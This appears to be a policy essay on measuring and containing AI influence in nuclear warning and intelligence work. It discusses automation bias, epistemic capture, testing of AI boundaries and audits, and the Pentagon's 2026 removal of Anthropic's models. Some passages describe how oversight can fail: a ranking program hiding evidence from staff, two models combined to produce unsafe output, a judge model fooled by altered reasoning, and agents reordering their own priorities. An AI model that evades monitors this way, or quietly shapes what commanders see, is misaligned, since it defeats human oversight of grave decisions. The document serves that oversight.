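AI contributed to three of the four items, but its contributions did not matter equally. If the commander would act on any probability above 50 percent, the chatbot's inference was decisive, because without it the probability falls to 40 percent. The translation and the tag were not decisive, because removing both still leaves the probability at 67 percent. With a threshold of 70 percent, however, removing both would also change the decision. Whether an AI contribution was decisive therefore depends on the threshold as well as the evidence, and a record should include both.

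This is more useful to an investigator than a count of AI tools. Reviewers with an hour to spare should check the supply records behind the chatbot's inference before they check the fuel truck.

The ratios in this calculation are analysts' estimates. An analyst who trusts chatbots too much might give the inference a ratio of 9 when it should be 2, and correcting it would lower the total to 57 percent. Staff could base the ratio on the chatbot's past record with similar questions, if anyone has kept one. Without a record, they should try a range of values and see whether the decision changes.

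It also assumes that nothing would have taken the AI item's place. Without the translation program, the agency might have used a human translator who produced the same sentence. AI would then have sped up the work without affecting the conclusion, and removing the item would exaggerate AI's influence. For the chatbot's inference, the fair comparison might be an analyst reading the same supply records, who could have reached the same view or seen nothing unusual.

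The most serious errors come from items that depend on one another. Suppose the chatbot had based its inference entirely on the translated message and the image tag. Its answer would add no new evidence, and the correct probability would be 40 percent, not 86. A mistake in the translation could also affect the chatbot's answer. If staff removed the translation and gave the chatbot's answer no independent weight, only the human source and the tag would remain, and the probability would be 25 percent. Staff can make this correction only if the provenance record shows what the chatbot read.

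Investigators can also miss AI's influence when two AI items support the same conclusion. If a second, independent chatbot item also had a likelihood ratio of 9, the combined probability would be 98 percent. Removing either item would still leave 86 percent, so investigators who tested one item at a time would find neither decisive. Removing both would leave 40 percent. Investigators should therefore remove AI items in groups as well as singly, starting with all the items that came from the same model.

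The measure fails completely when AI chose which items people saw. Suppose a program ranked the incoming messages and put two too far down for anyone to read. One, with a likelihood ratio of 1/2, announced a scheduled exercise. The other, with a ratio of 1/3, reported that the brigade's warheads were still in storage. Had the staff read both, the odds would have been 6 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1, a probability of 50 percent. The program lowered nobody's estimate and wrote nothing in any report, so there are no AI items to remove, and the calculation assigns it no influence.

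To find that kind of influence, the command has to keep a list of the messages the program held back, and someone has to read a random sample of them. One analyst could read a few dozen low-ranked messages a day. If the sample repeatedly contains evidence that would have changed an assessment, the ranking is affecting assessments more than its users realize.

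## Informing the decision-maker, and what people do with the information

A full record of what AI contributed to a briefing may run to hundreds of entries, and a president deciding whether to launch on warning may have six minutes, so someone has to reduce the record to a few words before the call begins. This summary helps only if the leader responds to it sensibly, and experiments on how people respond give less reassurance than promises of human control do.

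### What a leader can use in a few minutes

The shortest option is a one-line disclosure, such as "the report that launchers have left comes from an AI summary nobody has checked". It takes about five seconds to say and gives the leader something specific to ask about. A similar disclosure on the report about the Chinese ship would probably have led someone to ask for the manifest before any aircraft took off. But if a briefing contained 20 claims that relied on AI at some stage, the disclosures would take about 100 seconds, more than a quarter of the president's six minutes.

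Staff could limit disclosure to AI contributions that would change the decision. In the earlier missile brigade example, removing the chatbot's inference lowered the estimate from 86 percent to 40 percent. Staff could report this in one line, "Without one unchecked AI inference, we would put this at 40 percent," but only if they have done the calculation beforehand.

A confidence statement is also quick, and a commander can compare it with a threshold set in advance. It works if the system is calibrated, meaning that about 87 percent of the claims it marks "87 percent" are true. The main objection, made well in an opinion piece in the Highland County Press, a local newspaper, is that the figure means almost nothing outside the situations for which engineers validated the system.

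Suppose such claims are right 87 percent of the time in familiar situations and 50 percent of the time in unfamiliar ones. If four in five situations are familiar, about 80 percent of the claims are true. If a crisis makes four in five situations unfamiliar, only about 57 percent are true, but the screen still shows 87. A less precise but more honest statement would be "tested in exercises, never on a real dispersal."

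A separate assessment made without AI gives the leader something to compare with the AI-assisted one. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a presentation about safety reviews, Stein (2026) warns that reviewers who routinely see AI output before forming a judgment start to work differently and struggle to notice the change. Reviewers may also assume that nothing is wrong when the system flags no problem. A team that writes its assessment before seeing the AI output avoids both problems. However, this requires extra people, the team's assessment may be the worse of the two, and its sources may already contain AI output. When the two assessments disagree, the leader has only minutes to choose between them, but the disagreement shows which claim to question.

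The last option is an adviser whose job is to ask which claims depend on AI and who has checked them. The adviser can study the records before the call, so the leader doesn't have to understand language models. But the questions can become a formality. Israeli military intelligence set up a devil's advocate office after the surprise attack of 1973, and Israel was surprised again in October 2023. An adviser also needs enough authority to delay a briefing, and any gaps in the records limit what the adviser can learn from them.

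For a nuclear decision, it is probably best for an adviser to bring the decision-maker a short list of the AI claims that matter and a separate, AI-free assessment of whether an attack is under way. No staff has enough people to produce an AI-free version of everything else.

### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation or to do nothing because the machine raised no alert. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment.

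People have died both when operators relied on faulty automated output and when they rejected correct output. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification of the Patriot, an American air defense missile system, contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The operators' established practice was to rely on the automated settings, according to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

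That second paper, from May 2026, presents its results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The researchers compared 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile, using the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

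Kahn and colleagues measured the two errors using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets changed to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. The comparison is clearer when limited to rounds in which the AI advice was wrong. The estimated chance of following that advice was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI.

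The published rates of rejecting correct advice, 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public, probably include many people who rejected nothing. The cadets' rate is 229 of 516 rounds, and 516 is about the number of easier rounds with any AI advice, including advice that agreed with the participant's first answer. About half of those rounds, or 258, would have had correct advice. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in almost nine of every ten of those 258 rounds, yet they had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly. Most of the cadets counted as rejecting advice were presumably right already and kept their answer.

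A rough correction is to assume that cadets were as accurate in these rounds as in practice. They would then have started with a wrong answer and received correct advice about 59 times. They changed their answer about 29 of those times, so they rejected the good advice in roughly half of these cases. They would also have started with a right answer and received wrong advice about 199 times, and they followed it 20 times, or 10 percent. On this estimate, the cadets were still much more likely to reject helpful advice than to accept harmful advice.

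The cadets also responded to how the researchers described the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when told it had "undergone extensive testing and training", and in 4.6 percent when told it was "still undergoing testing". Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference. The supposedly well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other, so Kahn and colleagues are generous in treating these results as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets were trusting a description, which would be sensible in service only if the description were true.

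### From students to commanders

The public sample came from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier study, which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice in 20 percent of rounds. The share was 25 percent for those who knew a little and 16 percent for those with the strongest background. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

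However, this measure counts people who switched to the right answer along with those who switched to the wrong one, so changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. Participants also got only about 53 percent of the practice rounds right, little better than guessing, which gave them good reason to take advice.

Horowitz and Kahn argued that a public sample could stand in for military personnel, partly because fairly junior staff would do such a job and there was no reason to expect them to differ from the public. The later study suggests that West Point cadets, at least, do differ. It can't show whether training is the cause, because the academy also selects its students, and because the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common.

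Neither sample resembles commanders, and the task resembles a commander's work even less. A cadet sees the aircraft, but a president hears a conclusion about a missile brigade without seeing the photograph. The harder rounds were closer to the president's position because they hid one of the three features completely, so participants could not always verify the advice. The researchers excluded these rounds from their measure of automation bias for that reason. Their results therefore apply best to a junior officer at a screen who can look at the original evidence.

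Experience may also make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review finding that people made more automation errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. A commander who has received a hundred good AI summaries has less reason to check the next one.

The Pentagon could learn more about how AI tools affect their users by studying its own, since three million people are eligible to use GenAI.mil. But Defense One (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring these effects. A former senior military official suggested that the urgency of deployment might be the reason.

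### What an "AI-generated" label does

Experiments on labels have mostly used news and political messages, and their results conflict. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change that shift or how accurate people thought the message was, even though about 95 percent of those who saw a label believed the label.

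Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling a headline as AI-generated made it seem less accurate, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was a third as large as that of labeling a headline false. Readers tended to assume that an AI had written the whole headline without supervision.

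So a label may do nothing, or it may reduce trust in correct and incorrect claims alike. A commander needs to distinguish correct claims from incorrect ones, and neither experiment found that a label helps with this. The cadets' indifference to whether an AI or a person had advised them also suggests that a label doesn't help. A disclosure should therefore state what the AI did and whether anyone checked its work.

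People reading the news rarely investigate a headline, though, while an analyst who sees a label can open the source or call the office that wrote the report. The main value of a label in a command may be that it prompts analysts to check the report, which these experiments did not measure. An agency could test this by giving two groups of analysts the same reports, some with planted errors, labeling them for only one group, and counting how many errors each group found.

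### Petrov and the satellite alarm

Supporters of human control often cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a satellite warning system mistook reflected sunlight for American missiles. The system reported one launch and then four more. Petrov judged the alarm false and, by his own account, telephoned headquarters to report a malfunction. He reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also doubted the system, which was new, and ground radar showed nothing.

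Petrov's judgment drew on knowledge the software lacked about how an enemy would behave and how far to trust the machine. But his reasoning was fallible. Ground radar couldn't yet have seen missiles that had only just left the United States, so the lack of radar detections was at first weak evidence of a false alarm. And his rule that a real attack would be large would have pointed toward war if he had seen NORAD's 1979 exercise data, which simulated an all-out attack. He later said he had not been certain.

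How much depended on Petrov is disputed. He is popularly credited with saving the world, but Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a decision to launch required confirmation from several sources. Russia has an interest in presenting its system as safe, but the argument is plausible. If Petrov had reported the alarm as real, his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation, or they might have believed him, at a time of unusually high tension. Nobody can know which, and the incident is better evidence of what a reviewer needs than of what reviewers normally do.

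### Lavender and routine approval

Reporting on Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected militants in Gaza, describes very different reviewers. According to Keating, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported in April 2024 that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system early in the war, despite evidence that it erred as much as 10 percent of the time. Some of the magazine's sources said they spent about 20 seconds on each person, often only to confirm that the target was a man.

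That check could catch only one kind of error. A man the system had wrongly linked to Hamas would pass it, and the approval would look the same as one made after an hour's investigation.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong. They cite later reporting by The Washington Post and attribute the way staff used Lavender to the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

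If the +972 account is right, individual reviewers trusted the machine too much or had no time to question it. If Kahn and colleagues are right, commanders had decided in advance how much error to tolerate, and reviewers were carrying out that policy. Training reviewers to be skeptical would help in the first case but do little in the second, because commanders would already have accepted the errors. An investigator should therefore read the rules reviewers worked under before blaming their psychology.

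### Epistemic capture

Keating calls the false report about the Chinese ship an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That description fits the analyst, who trusted a chatbot's answer, better than it fits the commanders, who apparently didn't know a chatbot was involved. They trusted an ordinary intelligence report, as commanders usually have to.

In *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* (2026), a speech in Washington on 11 September, Shanahan warned that the most advanced models increase automation bias and also bring "something more insidious and potentially more dangerous", the risk of "epistemic capture". His main message was that the most consequential nuclear risks may come from AI that speeds up decisions, acts on people's behalf, and changes what commanders believe to be true.

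Epistemic capture is best understood as a condition in which AI has shaped so much of what commanders know that they have no independent way to check it. It differs from automation bias, in which an officer has evidence that contradicts the AI, such as a radar picture, but gives it too little weight. A captured officer may be careful, but AI has selected, translated or summarized everything the officer reads. That includes the material the officer would use to check the AI, so advice to be more skeptical would achieve little.

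War on the Rocks (2026) describes a closely related problem as the "triage trap". An AI highlights one building while aircraft have only minutes of fuel left, and the commander never sees the alternatives it filtered out. This differs from automation bias, in which people misjudge options they can see. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, a research center at the US National Defense University, describes how the problem can reinforce itself. Commanders act on outputs because the outputs fit the model's picture, the results return to the system as data, and the picture then seems better confirmed even though nobody has checked it against reality.

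Private suppliers, rather than the military, may decide what information officers see. Small Wars Journal's *Epistemic Delegation* (2026) uses the term in its title for states' reliance on private systems to produce, organize and interpret the knowledge behind military decisions. If a supplier changes how its software ranks reports, officers may get a different picture of the war without having changed any policy of their own.

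Capture can also develop slowly as people lose the skill to object. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that commanders develop intuition through practice and that AI gradually takes the practice away. They add that shared models reduce the variety of views that might help someone notice what the models miss. Their argument is from military theory and builds on the writings of the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, but it has a practical implication for the AI-free assessment team, whose members need to keep doing the work without AI to stay good at it.

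The existing experiments can't measure epistemic capture, because participants who see the aircraft always have evidence besides the advice. A test would have to control everything participants read for days or weeks, then check whether they could still discover that what they had read was false.

### When a human in the loop can contain AI influence

In nuclear command, having a human in the loop has historically meant more than having someone approve a launch. The Arms Control Association quotes a description in which people also "verify and analyze the information" from the warning systems and deal with technical faults. Someone who does that can stop an AI error only if they have time, a source of information that doesn't depend on the same AI, knowledge of what the AI contributed, and freedom to refuse.

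| Condition | Petrov in 1983 | Commanders with the ship report | Effect of a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes | Enough to call off the boarding | Usually removes it |
| Independent source | Ground radar, though it could not yet confirm | Available once officials examined the report | Often weakens it |
| Knowledge of the machine's part | He knew the satellite system had raised the alarm | None until officials examined the report | Weakens it unless staff have prepared |
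| Freedom to refuse | Yes, at some personal risk | Yes | Leaves the right but raises the cost |

AI may leave decision-makers less time to check the information they receive. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics at a September 2026 hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results. Leaders in a nuclear crisis may also have far more to read. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, expect AI to overwhelm leaders with information while speeding up escalation and amplifying their blind spots. A leader who receives twice as many reports in the same six minutes has half as long for each, and is more likely to ask an AI to summarize them.

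Extra time doesn't help a decision-maker much without an independent source of information. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* argues that meaningful oversight is plausible when people have independent inputs, but may be an illusion when they rely on the same inputs as the machine. An enemy attack could destroy some of the independent inputs, and a staff under pressure could stop using them because everyone turns to the fastest tool.

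Knowing what part AI played is the easiest condition to protect, because staff can do most of the work before a crisis. Freedom to refuse is harder to protect, even though no state has announced that officers must obey an AI. An officer who passes on a false alarm has followed procedure, while one who dismisses a real attack may have destroyed the country's ability to respond. Petrov said his superiors later reprimanded him for failing to keep up his log during the alarm. A command that wants people to question machines should decide in advance that an honest refusal won't end a career, and should let people practice refusing in exercises.

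When these conditions are missing, a person can still approve or reject what appears on the screen, and the state can still truthfully report that a human made the decision. That satisfies the pledges of human control over nuclear use, but it doesn't contain AI's influence on the decision. Preparation can partly protect the three conditions other than time, but the only complete remedy for too little time is a policy that doesn't require a leader to decide before the missiles land.

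## Testing the boundary and taking AI out

A commander who says that AI plays no part in the nuclear warning assessment may have a map, a network diagram and provenance records to support the claim. These documents show what the people who made them believed about the system at the time. To check those beliefs, testers can send marked data through the system, run it without AI, or search old reports for undeclared AI. They should also let outsiders repeat the work.

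### Planting details and looking for them

During an exercise, testers can add invented details to an AI component's output to see where that output spreads. For example, they might add a sentence to the AI summarizer's output about a fictional 94th Missile Brigade borrowing 37 fuel trucks. They then search for the brigade and its trucks in every assessment, database, slide and recording of a spoken briefing. The detail has to be in the content because a hidden tag would disappear as soon as someone retyped the sentence. Each AI component needs its own detail so that testers can tell which one a leak came from.

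If the 37 trucks appear in a warning assessment that its writers certified as free of AI, the boundary has failed, and the documents in between should show where. Testers should also plant a few details that are supposed to get through, for instance to an advisers' briefing that is allowed to use the summarizer. If they can't find those details, their search is too weak to support any conclusion about the details that were supposed to be blocked.

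A test that finds no planted details past the boundary covers only the routes staff used during the exercise. If a route carries one in twenty AI items, testers who plant 20 details have a 64 percent chance of catching it (1 − 0.95²⁰), and they need to plant 59 to reach 95 percent. They will also miss an analyst who leaves out a planted detail, such as a report of trucks, but keeps the AI's conclusion that a brigade is moving, and a program that influences a watch officer only by ranking messages.

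Marked test data can do harm if it escapes into live systems, as when simulated missiles appeared on NORAD's live screens in 1979. Testers should choose details that nobody could mistake for an attack, and delete the data afterward. Otherwise, a planner may find the fictional 94th Brigade in a database two years later and assume it is real.

Testers can plant errors instead of harmless details if they also want to know how well people check what they pass on. Richard and colleagues recommend a version of this for teams of AI agents, in which testers alter a correct message as one agent hands it to another, then record whether the error spreads, fades or gets caught. Planting errors lets a command measure how often its endorsement checks catch them, instead of guessing.

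### Running the same exercise without AI

Under the strict definition of noninterference, a warning desk must see exactly the same thing whether or not the AI has done anything. Testers can approximate this comparison with human staffs by randomly assigning them to work through the same scenario with or without AI tools. If AI has no influence on the warning assessment, the two groups' assessments should differ no more than assessments by staffs with identical tools.

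Staffs disagree even without AI, which makes its effect hard to detect. For example, six of ten staffs working with AI might recommend an alert, compared with three of ten working without it. Even if AI made no difference, random assignment would produce a gap at least that wide about 37 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of that size, testers would need about 40 staffs of each kind, which no nuclear command has. A more practical test would give individual watch officers many short scenarios and compare their probability estimates and reasons as well as their final decisions.

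The AI adds variation of its own. In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, two staffs give a planning agent the same problem and receive different options, although neither has made a mistake. Testers therefore have to run the AI-assisted version several times to learn how much it varies before comparing it with anything else.

Testers can run cheaper experiments with agents alone. They can record every model answer and database result during a run, then replay the run with one item changed. They can also give an agent the same task with and without its accumulated memory. These experiments can show what the agent would have done differently, but not how the officers around it would have reacted.

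Matching decisions by staffs with and without AI don't prove that AI had no influence. The scenario may have been so clear that everyone would have reached the same answer, or the staffs without AI may have relied on a database that a classifier had been filling for years. If the staffs without AI could not finish the exercise, the command has learned that it depends on AI for that work, even if its diagrams show no such dependence.

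### Auditing old reports

People behave differently in an exercise because they know someone is watching, so an audit examines reports they wrote during ordinary work. Inspectors, rather than the offices being audited, draw a random sample from all the reports that contributed to nuclear assessments over a period such as the past year. For each report, they ask the author what tools were used, search the command's stored chatbot answers for close matches, and trace the main claim back to an original document. An AI-text detector can help them decide which reports to examine first, but it can't show for certain whether AI wrote the text.

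The audit has found a failure when AI contributed to a report and the record doesn't mention it. The failure is serious when the conclusion would not have passed the commander's threshold without the undeclared contribution.

If inspectors check 100 reports and find no undeclared AI, as many as 3 percent of all reports could still contain it, at 95 percent confidence. In a year with 20,000 reports, that would be 600. This assumes that inspectors notice every case. If they catch only half, the limit rises to about 6 percent. Inspectors can measure their catch rate by having a few authors secretly use AI on sample reports and counting how many of those reports they detect.

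Two officials who spoke anonymously to DefenseScoop at a conference in September 2026 show why AI use is hard to trace. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes one who had told their team not to bring in any product they hadn't run through AI at least once. An audit of that office that checked only whether AI had been involved would flag everything, so inspectors would have to ask what the AI did. The other official paid for Claude personally and could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. If any of that work ends up at the office, the government's chatbot logs won't show it.

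Inspectors should also count how often reviewers rejected AI output and read the reasons they gave. Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine. An approval rate of 99 percent could result from either.

### Independent reviews and nuclear fail-safe reviews

The people who built a boundary tend to test the routes they already thought of. Independent reviewers should be able to choose their own samples, run their own tests, interview junior staff without a supervisor present, and report to someone outside the command, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee. If the command refuses them access to a system, they should report the command's claims about that system as unverified. A favorable review shows only that these reviewers found nothing in the time and with the access they had.

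Nuclear forces have their own form of independent review, the fail-safe review, which looks for ways to make accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons less likely. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, describes these reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic. The American practice dates from the early 1990s, when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney commissioned a review led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. Congress ordered another in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2022. The act became law in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT was released, so its drafters were very unlikely to be thinking of chatbots in intelligence offices. Little about the review's findings is public, and outsiders can't tell how closely it examined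 AI.

NTI wants every nuclear-armed country to conduct reviews that account for AI. It argues that three assumptions behind earlier reviews may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central to decisions, and that engineers can adequately test the technology. It also wants governments to examine AI used outside command and control, in intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting. A review team would need both AI developers and nuclear operators because, according to NTI, the people who build advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations and many operators don't understand the models.

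The wider scope is the most valuable part of this proposal, since a review confined to launch systems would not cover an intelligence report about a cargo ship. But fail-safe reviews have been too rare to keep up with AI. The two American reviews were about thirty years apart, and a command may now change models several times while one review is under way. Reviewers should therefore also check whether the command retests its own boundary, and what it does when a test fails.

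### Turning test results into a case

Test results alone don't establish that AI is contained. An assurance case sets out a claim about a system, the evidence for it, and the argument that the evidence supports the claim. A command might claim that nothing from its AI summarizer reaches the warning assessment. Its evidence might be that testers planted 59 details in the summarizer's output during a March exercise and found none of them in the assessment. The argument would be that the exercise resembled normal operation, with the same connections, permissions and workload. A critic could accept the evidence and still reject the claim, for instance because the backup network was switched off during the exercise.

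Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices and concluded that AI agents do the most to weaken the argument for relying on test results. A command can run every required test on an agent and get accurate results, yet still not be justified in concluding that the agent will behave the same way in service. Richard and colleagues sort the eight assumptions that agents weaken into four groups.

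| Group | What testers usually assume | How an AI agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can describe the system's behavior, inputs and connections in advance | It chooses sources, tools and actions while it runs |
| Stability | Repeated trials sample the same process, results stay valid until someone declares a change, and the goal stays fixed | Each step affects the next, memory builds up, and the agent may reorder its own priorities |
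| Composability | Parts that behave well separately will behave much the same when connected | Agents pass each other free text, so each receives inputs that nobody tested |
| Supervisability | A person understands the system and has the time and authority to step in | It may do more, and faster, than one person can follow |

The composability problem can be large. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, in which an attacker combined two models that each complied with less than 3 percent of harmful requests when attacked alone, and together they produced unsafe output 43 percent of the time. The experiment did not involve a command system, but it shows why certificates for individual models are weak evidence that a team of them is safe.

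The stability problem is easier to miss. In the scenario about the warships' shared picture of the sea, the officer who takes over at midnight receives both what the sensors observed and what the agent inferred from earlier observations, and the display doesn't distinguish between them. These stored inferences affect what the agent does next. The agent had none when testers certified it, but nobody has changed the software or its version number since, so no rule requires a new test. The navy could freeze the agent's memory to preserve the certified configuration, but then the agent could no longer carry the picture from watch to watch, which was the reason for having the agent.

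Richard and colleagues conclude that public evidence can't support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for command and control". They think narrower claims are still possible if the methods behind them mature:

- The agent is trusted only for a stated role under stated conditions. Makers of self-driving cars do this by listing the roads, weather and speeds a car can handle, though a battlefield is harder to describe and an enemy will try to change it.
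- Testers can recognize a bad sequence of steps even when the final answer looks acceptable.
- Ordinary software checks the most consequential actions against written rules, and blocks forbidden ones before they happen.
- The agent's results vary from run to run by no more than a declared amount.

Blocking rules are the most useful of these for containment because an inspector can test them without predicting what the model will try, for example by checking whether an agent can write to the archive that warning staff read. Judging the agent's steps is less dependable, particularly when another language model does the judging. In a 2026 experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 percent. Richard and colleagues would use such judges to decide what people should examine, but would not rely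 on them for certification.

They did not assess whether supervisability can be recovered, because that depends on experiments with human operators, which their review did not cover. The omission matters because human oversight is what governments promise most often. They write that until someone sets criteria for human oversight, the promise "rests on the presence of an operator rather than on evidence".

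### Giving evidence an expiry date

A command that keeps changing its system needs to decide in advance when each test result is no longer valid. Some changes should invalidate a result immediately, such as a new model, a new supplier or wider permissions for an agent. Other changes happen gradually or go unreported, so each result also needs an expiry date.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each month that someone adds a connection and doesn't record it. The chance that a boundary test still describes the system falls to 73 percent after three months, 53 percent after six and 28 percent after a year. A command that wanted to keep that chance at 70 percent or higher would have to repeat the test every three months. The 10 percent is invented, but a command could estimate its own figure from the number of unrecorded connections it finds at each retest.

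Testers can also keep a frozen copy of an agent as they certified it and regularly give it a sample of the inputs that the one in service receives. If the two begin to respond differently, the agent in service has changed, even if its version number hasn't. Someone then has to decide whether the change is acceptable. Richard and colleagues recommend assigning the remaining uncertainty to a named owner. That person should also have the power to take the agent out of service when the evidence supporting it expires, or else it will stay in use past that date.

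### Removing one company's models

Removing a component is a good test of whether a command knows where the component is. In 2026 the Pentagon ordered staff and contractors to remove all of Anthropic's products, though because of a dispute with the company and not as a test.

CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* describes the first memo, which Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, signed on 6 March. The order covered every system and network in the department, including, according to CBS, those for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defense and cyber warfare. Naming these systems doesn't show that Claude was running in any of them, because an order this broad would mention the most important systems whether or not they contained the software. A source told CBS that Claude was mainly used to sort and summarize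 intelligence reports, so any effect on nuclear decisions may have been indirect.

Only Davies could grant an exemption. She would consider one only for mission-critical work that directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative. The requesting office also had to submit a plan to reduce the risk.

The order also affected contractors. In April, General Atomics' *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026) told suppliers to review the memo and comply. Hegseth had originally told contractors to end all business with Anthropic. Anthropic argued that the designation applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of work for the department, and the Pentagon did narrow Hegseth's announcement.

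The deadline moved twice, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) found from the memos.

| Date in 2026 | Order | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth announces the ban and allows six months | 27 August |
| 6 March | First memo allows 180 days | 2 September |
| 2 April | Second memo, nearly identical, restarts the 180 days | 29 September |
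| 9 July | Air Force Research Laboratory writes to its contractors | 1 September, with a report on all uses by 1 August |

Forecasts of how long the work would take varied widely. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March that it would take more than a month just to start moving off the products in use in the Iran war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Three days later, Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) reported users' estimate that the replacement could take 18 months. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models. He said that everything in Maven had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, as Vincent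 reports.

The BBC reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). That was just over seven months after Hegseth's announcement and about a week after the final deadline. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems.

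The courts did not stop the removal. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the August ruling against the designation left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. A federal appeals court then upheld the blacklisting on 25 September (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Both decisions could stand because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws.

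### How well the Pentagon knew where Claude was

The Pentagon evidently knew about its largest use of Claude, because it replaced the model in Maven well before the deadline. It seems to have known much less about its contractors' use of Anthropic products. The Air Force Research Laboratory gave contractors about three weeks to search their systems for anything from Anthropic and report it through an online form. A complete inventory of AI components would already have listed these products. Breaking Defense explains that software companies build on one another's products, so the people using an application may not know that it relies on Anthropic. Self-reporting also misses anything a contractor fails to find or chooses not to disclose.

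Michael's figure of 90 percent implies that someone had a list of the classified work, or at least a rough idea of its size. But he qualified it with "I'd say about", and the Pentagon has not published the total. The public record consists mostly of memos that reporters obtained, officials' remarks and news reports. It doesn't show how many systems contained Claude, whether any belonged to NC3, whether Davies granted exemptions, or whether anyone searched for leftover copies afterward. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the removal was complete or missed uses that nobody had listed.

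Even a complete removal of Claude would have tested only part of what containment requires, because the Pentagon replaced it with models from other companies. That showed the Pentagon could change suppliers but did not test whether its staff could work without AI. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* notes that swapping models on a classified network takes minutes, while retraining people who rely on one takes much longer. The swap also made any earlier tests of Maven with Claude out of date.

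Uninstalling a model does not remove what it wrote. Claude's summaries may remain in reports, databases and target files under analysts' names, and no public order required anyone to look for them. Staff could find them only if provenance records made at the time identified the model as the source.

A command could learn more by planning a smaller removal as a test. It could switch off one model for a week without a replacement, in an office where a delay would do little harm, and write down everything that stopped working. Complaints could reveal users who were missing from the map. Staff could then try to find every document the model had contributed to in the previous month, which would test their records as well as their inventory.

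### Questions for anyone who says AI is contained

An inspector or legislator can ask:

- What kinds of software do you count as AI, and which systems and offices does your claim cover?
- Are you limiting what AI may decide, where it may run, or where its output may go?
- When did someone last try to get AI output across the boundary, and did they use the backup routes?
- Which warning sources would still work if you switched off every AI tool today, and who has practiced using them?
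- How many past reports have you checked for undeclared AI, who chose them, and what did you find?
- How often do reviewers reject AI output, and how many planted errors do they catch?
- Which AI contributions would have changed your last major assessment if you had left them out?
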